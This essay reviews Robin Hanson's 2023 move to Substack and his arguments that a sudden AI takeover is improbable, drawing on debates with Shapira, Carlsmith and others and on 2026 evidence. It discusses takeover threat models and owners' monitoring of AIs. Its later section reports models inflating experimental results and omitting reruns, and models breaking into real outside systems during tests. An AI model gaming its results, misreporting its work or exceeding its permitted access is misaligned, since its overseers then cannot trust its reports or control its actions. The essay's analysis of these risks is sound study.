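# Robin Hanson's 2023 posts on AI doom and the move of Overcoming Bias to Substack

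## What changed at Overcoming Bias in 2023?

Early in 2023, Robin Hanson moved his blog, Overcoming Bias, from its own website to Substack, a company that hosts newsletters. Over the following months he wrote a series of posts against the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Many of the people he was arguing with belonged to the rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clearer reasoning that had grown in part out of Overcoming Bias, which began in 2006. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who made his name with two books and with work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. *The Elephant in the Brain* is about the motives people hide from themselves, and *The Age of Em* describes a future society of ems, which are computer emulations of particular human brains.

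### The group blog and the foom debate

Until 2009 Overcoming Bias was a group blog, and Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote most of its posts, according to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted very often. In August 2008, according to Overcoming Bias' *Monthly Archives* (2008), he told readers that he felt burned out and would take at most a week off, with daily quotations in the meantime. He planned to then finish a series on anthropomorphism and turn to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a community blog and forum, and the other contributors moved there too. Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as a personal blog.

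The two men's best-known disagreement dates from late 2008. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design could use each improvement to find the next, and might go from modest ability to far beyond human ability in weeks or less. This scenario, in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it overpowers the rest of the world, is called foom. In it, the outcome depends almost entirely on alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or humanity want, because nobody gets a second try. Hanson replied that useful innovations are mostly small, arise in many places and spread, so a single project would be unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else. He also expected ems to come before AI that people had designed from scratch. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in a post on Astral Codex Ten, later compared the debate's standing among transhumanists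 to that of the Lincoln–Douglas debates. But Alexander also thought that machine learning had progressed so much faster than brain uploading that Hanson's position was probably less relevant than it had been in 2008. In his view, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had taken over the case for gradual change.

In 2022 Hanson noticed that he had dropped out of the discussion of AI risk, though he had not changed his mind. The research group AI Impacts interviewed him in September 2019, and its summary, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, reports his view that it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, since people would know more about the problem later and the same resources had other uses now. In May 2022 Hanson (2022) made a similar point in *Foom update*, arguing that someone in the year 1000 could have done little useful thinking about how to control cars or international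 courts. Seven weeks later Hanson (2022) complained in *Why not wait on AI risk?* that the conversation had grown much larger while he seemed "no longer part of it", and that no one in it had engaged him for years. Both posts appeared on the old site, well before the move to Substack and before ChatGPT's release.

### The move to Substack

Hanson explained the move with a joke at his own expense. He wrote that he is innovative in some ways but lags behind in clothes, music and furnishings, and that he took a very long time to admit that a smartphone was a good idea. Having started at an independent website in 2006, he was naturally late to Substack as well. He did not mention AI or money in the announcement.

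Bryan Caplan, another George Mason economist, had also been pushing Hanson to move to Substack. Caplan had moved his own blog, Bet On It, and liked the result so much that he said he was in "a proselytizing frame of mind". He said he had been "especially leaning on" Hanson.

The exact day of the move is uncertain because the announcement is undated. The best evidence is the blog's feed, the file through which other programs pick up new posts. ooh.directory, a catalogue that tracks such feeds, lists five *Overcoming Bias* posts in January 2023 and none in February or March, although Hanson published an AI post on 3 March. A change of host would explain this gap, but according to the catalogue, gaps can also come from fetching errors. The web address of *Why Is Everyone So Boring?*, another Overcoming Bias post, still has the old site's ending, which suggests that Hanson wrote it before the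 move and imported it afterwards. A reader had linked to that post on LessWrong by 6 February, as the mirror site GreaterWrong shows. The move therefore most likely happened at the end of January or in February 2023.

Readers began arguing about the move at once. The sharpest critic in the comments under Hanson's announcement was Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist and independent researcher with a large website. Gwern called the move "a bad change". He argued that Substack is good at collecting money, which is no use to a writer who does not plan to charge for his posts, and poor at nearly everything else a blog needs. He complained that the blog had lost its tags, browsing by month and year, lists of posts by author, and sidebar of recent comments. He also disliked the pop-ups asking readers to subscribe and the way the software collapses long comment threads. He expected the company, which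 ran at a loss on investors' money, to squeeze its users sooner or later. He saw "no need to forcibly destroy the old site", since Hanson could have posted in both places if Substack's recommendations were worth having.

Most of those who answered him cared more about convenience. Several said they had seldom read Hanson because they had to remember to visit his site or found it hard to read on a phone, and now the posts would come to them. They expected a larger readership and cited Caplan, who had reported more readers and more engagement since his own move. One added that the philosopher Michael Huemer had seen the same. Gwern did not find the Caplan example persuasive, since Caplan had changed his style and subjects at about the same time. That is a fair objection, because nobody can say which change brought the readers. Another commenter suspected that easier access would mostly bring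 worse comments. One supporter proposed a bet between Gwern and Caplan on the readership figures.

It is unclear who was right about readership. The blog's *About* page now says it has "tens of thousands" of Substack subscribers, but there is no comparable figure for the old site to show whether readership grew. Gwern was partly right about money. By 2 May 2023 Hanson had paying subscribers, and in a post to them titled "Let's Talk" he conceded that he had so far offered no extra benefit for the fee. He then extended an invitation. One commenter on the move had suggested something similar, modelled on the economist Arnold Kling, who keeps his writing free and holds regular video discussions for paying subscribers.

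Losing the author lists and monthly archives mattered more for this blog than it would for most, because newcomers could use them to find what Hanson and Yudkowsky had written to each other in 2008. Much of that exchange took place in the readers' comments. One person asked Hanson about the old comments, particularly those on the foom debate, and got no reply in the thread. It is unclear whether he ever restored them. The debate's main posts are less likely to be lost because an e-book collects them.

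### Why AI, and how much of it

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a fluent chatbot, at the end of November 2022, and millions of people were using it within weeks. GPT-4, a stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023. In an open letter on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. Elon Musk signed the letter, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Yudkowsky declined to sign, explaining in an essay for *Time* a week later that the request did not go far enough. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, which governments would enforce by tracking computer chips and, as a last resort, by destroying a rogue data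 centre from the air.

Yudkowsky's new prominence renewed interest in Hanson, his old opponent. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, the political commentator Richard Hanania wrote that he had only recently learned that Yudkowsky and Hanson had been arguing for a decade and a half, and he listed Hanson's contributions going back to 2009. Hanania had Hanson on his podcast in mid-March. A month later, Hanson appeared on an episode of Bankless titled "Why Eliezer Yudkowsky is Wrong". Yudkowsky had recently given a very bleak forecast on the same cryptocurrency podcast.

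Hanson's own main pieces on AI from these months were the following.

- **3 March:** Hanson (2023), in *AI risk, again*, responds to the people on his Twitter feed who called the makers of ChatGPT irresponsible, and argues that a sudden AI takeover is improbable.
- **By 15 April:** Overcoming Bias' *AI fear is mostly fear of future* traces the alarm to a general discomfort with change and with unfamiliar descendants.
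- **14 April:** "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?", an essay in the online magazine *Quillette*, asks why people are so willing to "other" AIs, that is, to treat them with suspicion because they are different.
- **11 May:** "AI Risk Convo Synthesis" starts from a YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults, 46% of whom were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race.
- **25 May:** "To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI" invites readers to picture a world that somehow prevents, forever, any AI that might take control.
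- **By 29 June:** Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability* proposes extra legal liability for certain harms that AI systems cause, as a compromise with people more worried than Hanson is.

The *Quillette* essay was online by 14 April, the date in its web address and the day Panickssery (2023) shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum. It is sometimes dated 23 April because that date appears in the title of Panickssery's post. The liability proposal was published no later than 29 June, when a reply, Bayesian Investor's *Foom Liability* (2023), appeared on another blog.

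Six pieces in four months show a steady interest in AI, but not how much of the blog they took up. In late May 2023, the front page listed eight posts by Hanson, dated from 29 April to 26 May. Two were about AI, at a time when public argument about it was unusually intense. The other six covered UFO sightings, the sacred, where people get their values, and the human preference for associating with similar people. Eight posts are too few to establish AI's share of the blog from March to August, and a count from early April might well be higher.

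The surge is much clearer in Hanson's media coverage than on the blog. He keeps a dated list of interviews with him and articles that mention him, George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, sorted by subject. Under AI risk, it has one item for January and February 2023 combined and 21 for March to August: two in March, six in April, ten in May, one in June, none in July and two in August. The items are not of equal weight, since some are long conversations and others are news stories that quote him. For 2022, the list has more than twenty items on aliens, another of Hanson's interests, and one on AI risk. For March to August 2023, it has five on aliens.

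Ten months after he complained that nobody in the field engaged him, Hanson was debating AI risk with many people in the field. For the first half of May alone, George Mason University lists his conversations with Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Roman Yampolskiy, and with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, on whether to pause AI.

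Only the coincidence of dates links the move to Substack with the increased discussion of AI doom, and several facts suggest other causes. Hanson opened his March post with ChatGPT and the reaction on Twitter. His April post in Overcoming Bias starts from language models and mentions the calls for a "pause", and Bayesian Investor read the liability proposal as partly an answer to those calls. He had also written about AI risk on the old site the previous spring, to little response. The steepest rise came in other people's podcasts and articles, which did not depend on where he kept his blog. Substack's emails and recommendations may have brought some of these posts to more readers, as Caplan's admirers predicted, but that would not explain why Hanson chose the subject.

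Hanson has since gone back to writing about AI only occasionally. Of the twelve posts he published between 18 September and 26 October 2026, ten concern morality or cultural drift, his term for changes in a society's values and habits that no longer face enough pressure to keep them adaptive. In one of the ten, he warns that civilisations may go on rising and falling unless people find some way to drive adaptation other than "mass death and fragmentation". One of the other two posts is about why aliens might visit Earth. In the other, "Don't Other AIs", he returns to the complaint of his 2023 *Quillette* essay. That post drew 70 comments, more than twice as many as any of the other eleven.

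## Why did Hanson think a sudden AI takeover improbable?

Hanson made his main case on Overcoming Bias on 3 March 2023, in the post "AI Risk, Again". He expected AI to transform the world economy quickly by any ordinary standard. But he thought a sudden AI takeover, or "foom", very unlikely because it would require one small project to overpower everyone else combined, which has no precedent, as well as several other unlikely events.

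### Growth, control and the case for waiting

Hanson begins his argument with economic history. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, and he thinks the rate stays steady because almost every innovation is tiny compared with the whole economy. Growth has moved to a much faster rate a few times, most recently with farming and then with industry. If that pattern continues, he expects another such change in the next few centuries. The transition would last about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months. He thinks AI is the most likely cause, whether as ems or in some less familiar form. He estimates that even with today's technology, a fully automated factory would have a doubling time of a few months.

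An economy that doubles every fifteen years grows about 1.6-fold in ten years (2^(10/15)), while one that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in one year. Hanson's forecast is therefore hardly calm, but it is less frightening than foom because he expects large parts of the world to speed up together, as they did before. He also thinks a ten-year transition would give developers plenty of time to find alignment problems by ordinary testing.

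Managers, generals and politicians already serve themselves at the expense of the people they work for. Economists call these gains agency rents, and they arise because owners cannot fully watch the agents who serve them. Hanson treats the size of these rents as a rough measure of how badly we control our organisations. He says large organisations are in effect "super-intelligences" compared with any one person, yet competition between them keeps the rents tolerable.

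AIs might be harder to control than human managers, since their human owners would be slower, less competent and culturally more distant from them. Hanson thinks people could live with rents two or even four times as high. If managers now take, say, 5% of what a venture produces, a fourfold rise would bring their share to 20%, and the owners would still keep 80% of extraordinarily fast-growing output. If managers now take 25%, the same rise would leave the owners nothing. Hanson does not say what the present level is, so the claim is hard to check.

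Hanson says economists have not found that rents rise with the gap in intelligence between owner and agent, a point he repeats in his 2023 Quillette article *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* I doubt this is very reassuring, because economists have mostly studied people supervising other people, whose abilities differ far less than those of humans and advanced AIs.

Some ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but Hanson argues that humanity as a whole would do fine if each venture were only a small part of the world. Nearly all of his case for optimism depends on that condition, which would not hold in a foom scenario.

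Hanson also repeats his 2022 view that it is too early to do much about the problem. He would rather save resources for later, or spend them on controlling existing organisations better, for instance with decision markets, which use betting prices to forecast a decision's effects.

Hanson's case for waiting depends on his view that slowing AI down could do great harm. He fears that regulation would stop progress, whereas he says people who want a slowdown assume it would only delay progress a little. His main example is nuclear power, which he thinks fearful regulation has kept from most of its potential for seventy years. When the computer scientist Aaronson posted a recording of his 2023 conversation with Hanson in *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, a reader named Bill Kaminsky blamed cost instead. He cited estimates from the investment bank Lazard that a nuclear plant costs $8.48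 to $13.93 per watt to build, against $1.03 to $2.25 for wind. That doesn't settle the dispute, since regulation may be one reason the plants cost so much.

### How many things have to go wrong?

In the last part of the *Quillette* essay, Hanson put the probability of foom at "much less than one percent" and said that the scenario "stacks up too many unlikely assumptions". The assumptions in that essay and the March post are roughly as follows.

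1. An AI finds a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier method.
2. The method works across a very wide range of tasks, and goes on working through many orders of magnitude of improvement.
3. One project keeps the method from its rivals for the whole of the explosive period.
4. The AI is a full agent with its own plans and goals, and not a tool that other people direct.
5. Its goals change radically as it grows.
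6. Its owners, who test and monitor it heavily because it earns them so much, fail to notice or to stop it.

In March he had added that the system would need to be extremely good at internal coordination, which gets harder as any organisation grows.

A long list of conditions can make almost anything look improbable. To use invented numbers, if each of the six conditions has a 40% chance and they are independent, the chance of all six is 0.4^6, or about 0.4%. A critic who thinks two of the conditions are unnecessary gets 2.6% from the other four, more than six times as much. Dependence matters even more. If the first condition has a 40% chance, and each later one has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is about 13%. Hanson's estimate therefore depends more on whether all the conditions are needed, and whether each makes the next more likely, than on whether each sounds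 unlikely.

Critics disputed both points. A commenter on LessWrong noted that the fifth condition is unnecessary, because an AI whose goals were wrong from the start can be dangerous without changing them if it has the power to act on them. I think this objection is correct. Hanson might reply that testing would have revealed wrong goals early, but his argument would then depend more on the sixth condition. Another critic doubted the point about coordination, because training adjusts every part of a neural network toward a single objective, which no chief executive can do with a workforce.

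The longest reply came from Liron Shapira, who later started the podcast Doom Debates and accepts Hanson's label "doomer" for people who think advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Shapira (2023) argued that a foom would not depend on keeping a secret from rivals, because a superintelligent system could build a highly productive economy of its own from scratch. He also argued that the difference between a tool and an agent offers little protection, because a very capable tool would contain some agent-like part and need only a small modification to act as an agent.

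Hanson replied in the comments that Shapira kept assuming the point in dispute. An AI becomes far more intelligent than all its rivals only after it has foomed, so its superior intelligence cannot explain why its owners overlooked the early growth. This is a good reply, because it means the case for a sudden takeover has to explain what happens at the start, when the system is still ordinary.

A commenter who writes software argued that the oversight could be explained without a superintelligence, because AI companies had no good measure of dangerous abilities and nothing in place to halt a training run that crossed a threshold. He added that they did not even test their models robustly before release, citing Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Even ordinary software, which is much easier to inspect, is full of bugs. Hanson replied that businesses track their revenue in great detail and would soon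 investigate if customers were leaving. The commenter had the stronger argument because, as he pointed out, a system planning a takeover would hardly drive customers away first.

### Trends against mechanisms

These exchanges stem from a disagreement about method. Hanson mostly takes the outside view, forecasting from the record of similar past cases, while his critics take the inside view, reasoning from a causal model of the case at hand.

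Shapira asked what justifies extending a trend in this way. He gave the example of someone dropping a 100-megaton nuclear bomb on New York. To judge whether it would cause human extinction, he wrote, you would consider the energy released and the effects of losing a region 300 miles wide. You would not object that past economic transitions took years while an explosion takes minutes, because that trend, though real, is irrelevant. He suspected that people discover which trends are relevant only by working out the mechanism first.

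Others objected that the sample was too small. Hanson predicts the length of the next transition from three earlier ones (the arrival of humans, farming and industry), and three cases leave an enormous margin of error. This criticism weakens the ten-year figure, and so the claim that there would be time for testing, more than it weakens the broader observation that innovations have nearly always been small compared with the world.

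Hanson's argument also depends on which past cases count as similar to AI. Aaronson raised this issue in the discussion under his post, though he was replying to a reader and not to Hanson. He wrote that anyone can say there is "no evidence" for a new possibility by defining the class of similar past events narrowly enough. Before the Wright brothers flew, people who doubted powered flight knew about birds but did not think birds counted. Aaronson suggested that AI does have precedents of a kind, since more intelligent species have displaced less intelligent ones. Hanson relied on the record of innovations within the human economy, which leaves those cases out.

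Hanson replied to Shapira that critics who call his trends arbitrary "offer no other basis for estimating such rates". Shapira then argued that designs for an extremely capable planner are possible and probably simple, and asked why the path to one should be long. That is a fair question, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the rates. The bomb example works because physicists know what a 100-megaton explosion does. In 2023 nobody had a comparable model of an AI improving itself. I think Hanson was right to say that uncertainty alone does not justify a high probability of extinction, but it does not justify "much less than one percent" either.

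### The 2024 debate

Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira debated for two hours in the Doom Debates episode *Robin Hanson vs. Liron Shapira*, dated 8 July 2024. Shapira put the probability of AI doom at around 50%, and Hanson put it below 1%. Shapira meant the debate as a sequel to Hanson's 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, and he thought Yudkowsky had given up on debating Hanson again.

By then Hanson's list of conditions had grown to seven, including a new one that no other AI notices and opposes the takeover. Shapira (2024), in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, called listing conditions this way a known trick, because he could just as easily list everything that has to go right for humanity to survive. Hanson replied that if the conditions were not independent, Shapira had to name the underlying event that would make them happen together.

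The demand is reasonable, because for seven conditions to reach 50% together, each would need a probability of about 91% given the ones before it. Shapira's candidate for the common cause is an AI vastly more intelligent than the people watching it. Such an AI would probably evade monitoring and defeat its rivals, so the later conditions do tend to occur together. But Hanson's point from the year before still applies. The common cause exists only once the AI has pulled ahead, so it cannot make the first step more likely.

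Hanson and Shapira were also estimating slightly different things. Hanson's list describes a sudden explosion inside one project. Shapira said his forecast would still hold if the explosion were slower, and that even years or decades would be fast enough if people could not align the AI or catch up with it. On that view, several of Hanson's conditions are not needed.

Hanson attributed humans' power to culture, the ability to copy useful things from one another, because humans had large brains for a very long time before growth took off. He thought the spread of innovations usually matters more than their invention, which is why the world tends to grow together. Shapira drew the opposite lesson in the commentary he wrote after the debate. If spreading is the slow part, he argued, then an AI that can pass a discovery from one part of itself to another in under a millisecond ought to grow much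 faster than any society. This depends on there being one giant AI, an assumption Hanson had resisted during the debate. When Shapira imagined a very intelligent AI manipulating everyone on the internet at once, Hanson answered that this might work if there were only one, but that there could be billions at similar levels. Having many AIs would help if their levels were in fact similar, which was the original point of dispute.

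Hanson thought it "not at all crazy" that humans would still do some jobs better than AIs in 2100. He watches for danger by tracking the share of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people, and a sharp rise in the rate of automation would make him look more closely. In his commentary, Shapira compared this to tigers waiting until the Industrial Revolution to worry about humans. During the debate, he had argued that humans broke out of the ecosystem that keeps other species in check, and Hanson had replied that other animals had no institutions to monitor threats and coordinate a response. Such institutions help people only if the warning comes early enough.

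### The evidence from 2026

Evidence since then supports some of Hanson's premises and counts against others. His belief in gradual progress has held up fairly well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete half the time. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives the results as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026. Each full year brought an eight- to tenfold gain. That is very fast, but no single year stands out as a breakthrough.

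In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that are more open-ended or take people far longer, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The gains have come in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, while work that calls for judgment lags behind. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

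Hanson's sense of timing looks much weaker. In an addendum of 7 March 2023, he wrote that a language model could not even attempt to foom unless it was highly competent at designing and testing new system architectures. Models have started to acquire some of that competence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own work probably explained most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

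A twofold speed-up does not amount to foom. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then feed on itself until it produces superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress, though the doubling has already ruled out the strongest version of this objection, which he had seen economists endorse.

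A more direct test of Hanson's first condition came from the research group Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving two models 3,000 hours of AI chip time each to invent a new training method. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by reusing older ideas, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper did better but still fell short. An AI that cannot match the method in one ordinary research paper is not close to discovering one far better than all previous methods. However, Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

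Both models in that experiment also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Sol's write-up left out the reruns. The researchers caught this by checking the work, as Hanson said owners would, but they had to check all of it.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases of more serious behaviour, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

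These incidents weaken two of Hanson's premises. In 2023 he could reasonably say that chatbots were "especially unlike" the agents people feared, but that is no longer true. He also relied on owners to test their AIs carefully, and here the tests themselves caused the harm. However, the damage was limited and the company did find out. None of the four cases resembles an AI whose goals change radically as it grows, or one that hides its intentions until it is too strong to stop, so the incidents don't affect those parts of his argument. They matter more for his advice to wait to work harder on control until people could see concrete and serious problems in real systems, which they now can.

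Hanson's argument depends most on the premise that no project gets far ahead of the rest. So far this has held up. The two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index come from rival companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* But Hanson also thought that powerful techniques rarely stay secret within one project for long, and the evidence supports this less well. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders cannot tell how large an advantage those secrets give, or how long it will last.

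Job automation, the measure Hanson prefers, still gives no clear cause for alarm. Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work and found that none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. That is reassuring if Hanson is right about what to track, but if Shapira is right, we would expect the same result shortly before job automation stopped being a useful measure.

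## Is fear of AI mostly fear of change and of unfamiliar descendants?

Hanson argued that a sudden AI takeover is improbable, and he also tried to explain why so many people expect one. He thought they feared the future in general, and that AI had given them an unusually clear look at it. His explanation raises three separate questions: what causes the fear, whether the danger is real, and whether it would be bad for AIs to replace people. Hanson could be right about the cause and still wrong about the danger, since people sometimes fear real threats for poor reasons.

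### A future that was never aligned

In his April 2023 post, Hanson drew on four decades of talking to futurists and their audiences. He wrote that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes a distant one in plausible detail, as he had in *The Age of Em*, and then they become deeply uncomfortable. They usually calm themselves by thinking it is only science fiction, but ChatGPT made that harder to believe.

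He then argued that the future would not have been aligned with present values even without AI. His argument has three premises:

1. Human cultures are very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at roughly the rate of technological and economic change.
3. That rate will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

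If change came fifty times faster than it does today, a thousand years' worth would take twenty years. People would then live alongside more powerful descendants with very different values. Hanson saw foom as only a special case of this value drift.

He granted three differences between the two futures. In foom the descendants come from "metal and math" instead of sex and parenting, which he doubted mattered much. Change is also much faster, which he found implausible. Finally, foom is less likely to preserve the property rights of obsolete humans, because a single AI takes over instead of a whole world changing together. In the slower future, older minds might retire and live off their investments, though he admitted nothing guarantees this.

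That last difference deserved far more weight than Hanson gave it. One reader remarked that "all humans die" seemed an important further difference. Most people who fear AI fear something worse than a less comfortable retirement.

Hanson answered such readers in a note added to the post. He wrote that anyone who thinks AIs are far worse than future humans must also believe that human descendants would be far less likely to kill earlier generations, even if culture changed very quickly. He asked how sure they were of that. The challenge is fair, but a reader persuaded by it would still have as much reason to fear AIs, along with a new reason to fear future humans.

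### Where the fear comes from

In his Quillette essay of 14 April, Hanson called the reaction to AI a case of othering. He described othering as an attempt to present a united front, in which people refuse to trade or negotiate with outsiders when they expect a conflict or see a chance to dominate. He thought the last few centuries had shown that drawing enemies into trade usually works better. He attributed the othering of AI to prejudice against "a metal mind" and a fear of change that ignorance makes worse.

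On 11 May, in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he offered this as an explanation of the whole disagreement. He cited a study by the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which the median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 humans alive by 2100. Superforecasters, who have strong records in prediction, gave a median of 0.38%. Hanson had heard that the study covered four risks, and that long discussion narrowed the gap on all of them except AI. After more than a dozen recorded conversations of his own, he proposed a "one-factor model", in which people differ mainly in how much they favor humans over AIs.

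Hanson's evidence was that people who are more worried about AI also tend to see AIs as selfish, deceptive and good at coordinating, to give AI experiences less moral weight, and to believe that a stable human core will limit how far our values change. He thought these correlations would be puzzling if partiality did not explain them.

They are less puzzling than he suggested. Anyone who expects AIs to be deceptive and well coordinated has a reason to worry, whatever they feel about machines. Hanson allowed that seeing differences can cause othering as well as result from it. A reader gave a simpler explanation for the Karger and Tetlock result, which is that opinions converge on nuclear weapons, climate and bioterrorism because those risks have a historical and scientific record, and AI has nothing comparable. The LessWrong post *disentangling our terminal and instrumental values* attributes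 "maybe 10%" of the disagreement over AI safety to differences in values, which is also a guess, but much too small a share to be the main factor.

Surveys of the public give the theory mixed support. In the YouGov poll that Hanson quoted, younger people seemed more concerned about extinction than older people, which is odd if the cause is discomfort with change. A 2025 survey by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decisions, compared sixteen worries about AI. A model predicting concern from people's characteristics explained only 8% of the variation. People worried least about the suffering of AIs themselves. Hanson could cite that as evidence of othering, though most people may simply doubt that AIs can suffer.

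In "Defy Your Neck Hairs", Hanson traced the fear to a general habit of distrusting whatever differs most from the familiar. He wrote that powerful and unknown things can make the hairs on the back of the neck stand up. A commenter answered that humans also evolved specific fears of predators, parasites and hostile tribes, and that fear of AIs is appropriate if they behave like any of these. Hanson had already acknowledged in May that his temperament might matter, writing that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him more tolerant of strange styles of thought but does not obviously make him wrong. The same reasoning applies to people he disagrees with, who are not obviously wrong because they are less tolerant of such styles.

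Hanson's explanation fits the general public better than it fits his main opponents. One reader of the April post pointed out that he and his friends, like Yudkowsky, welcome most new technology. The philosopher Carlsmith (2024) wrote in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* that people like Yudkowsky are generally happy to care about the welfare of digital minds and do not mind that they run on silicon.

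Carlsmith also argued that some differences justify fear. If Bob likes to murder people and you don't, it is reasonable to want to control him as he gains power, and liberal tolerance has never required otherwise. He noted that every ethical view has to draw lines somewhere, for example to explain why it is acceptable to own a laptop but not a slave. He agreed that people have a long history of mistaking those who are merely different for murderers. But to tell whether people are making that mistake about AI or the opposite one, one has to ask how AIs would behave.

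### What would hold AIs back?

Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument in three steps. First, people who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill everyone or create a worthless future. Second, neither expectation is true. Third, the extra fear is therefore arbitrary partiality. As Carlsmith says, almost everything depends on the second step.

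Hanson defended that step in Quillette with two claims. The first is that companies will design AIs to think and act roughly like humans, so that they fit the jobs and social roles humans now fill. He granted that AIs might behave strangely in unusual situations and deceive people when they could get away with it, but said that humans do the same, which is why employers test and monitor workers.

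He put more weight on the other claim, that people stay peaceful mainly for reasons other than altruism. He imagined a "grabby" revolution, in which a coalition seizes everyone else's property. Working adults could do this to retirees. According to Hanson, economists think workers refrain mostly because of legal punishment and social disapproval, and because a first seizure would make later ones easier, and the first winners could be the next victims. AIs would face the same incentives even if they cared nothing for us.

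He also considered a milder revolt in which AIs take only their own freedom. Since AIs are easy to copy, competition would push their wages close to the cost of running them, so owning them as slaves would be worth little more than hiring them. He concluded that people should not enslave any AI that might resent it, and that the main danger was that fear would stop people from freeing AIs.

Carlsmith found this part of Hanson's case "under-argued". He argued that training an AI to fit into the human economy does not show that its values resemble human values in the ways that matter, and that Hanson was too quick to assume that laws protecting humans would still bind AIs once they held most of the hard power.

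The example of retirees supports Carlsmith. Workers and the police who would stop a massacre expect to grow old, and many of them have living parents, but no AI expects to become human. An AI coalition might also rob humans without making its own members feel less safe, much as European settlers took land from native peoples while keeping firm property rights among themselves. When a reader raised this kind of history under a later post, Hanson replied that AIs are not people from another continent, because they will not exist until we make and teach them. Hanson is then relying on the claim about similar values and abandoning the claim about incentives, which was supposed to hold even if AIs' values were not similar to ours.

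A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought it had missed an important part of Hanson's view, his denial that AIs would form a natural coalition against humans. Smart people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they have varied interests and little sense of themselves as a group. If AIs are similarly divided, future conflicts will have humans and AIs on both sides, and many takeover stories that treat "the AIs" as one agent become less convincing.

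Someone answered that this assumes many robustly aligned AIs. Without them, the person argued, AIs might well fail to unite, but the other outcomes would probably "look functionally the same for us". That assumption is a little stronger than necessary, since an AI with selfish aims could still find human allies useful. But the answer is right that division among AIs does not guarantee human safety. Rival powers have often fought over a territory without sparing its inhabitants.

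### Would replacement be bad?

Hanson's more radical claim is that people should not much mind if AIs eventually take over from them peacefully. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he compared building AIs to settling the solar system, with humanity expanding into "mind-space", the range of possible minds. He saw no strong reason to prefer the descendants who stayed at home. One reader drew the natural conclusion that Hanson did not deny that biological humans would end at some point, but did not mind it, which would be "a difference in values, not a difference in the predicted outcome".

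Hanson gave a philosophical basis for this a week later, in *Which Of Your Origins Are You?* He argued that people's values come from their genes, their culture and a great deal of accident, and give little guidance about worlds very unlike our own. To extend their values to such worlds, people must decide which of these influences to embrace and which to treat as error. They could embrace every accident or, at the other extreme, see natural selection, of genes and of ideas, as the core and count as error anything that will not help their descendants to win. Hanson could find no principled position between these extremes, and he leaned toward the second because embracing every accident was hard to accept.

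A reader tested this with a choice between two futures. In one, your descendants are mindless rodents that aliens carry all over the galaxy and never allow to die out. In the other, they are intelligent but far fewer and confined to Earth. Almost anyone would choose the second, even though the rodents do better at natural selection. Another reader saw no inconsistency in calling one's values an accident and still applying them to the far future. Both replies are convincing, because the lack of a tidy rule for sorting one's values is a poor reason to give up most of them.

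The thought experiment in "To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI" (25 May) usefully corrects anyone who compares a future with AI to the present, because Hanson thinks the present would not have lasted anyway.

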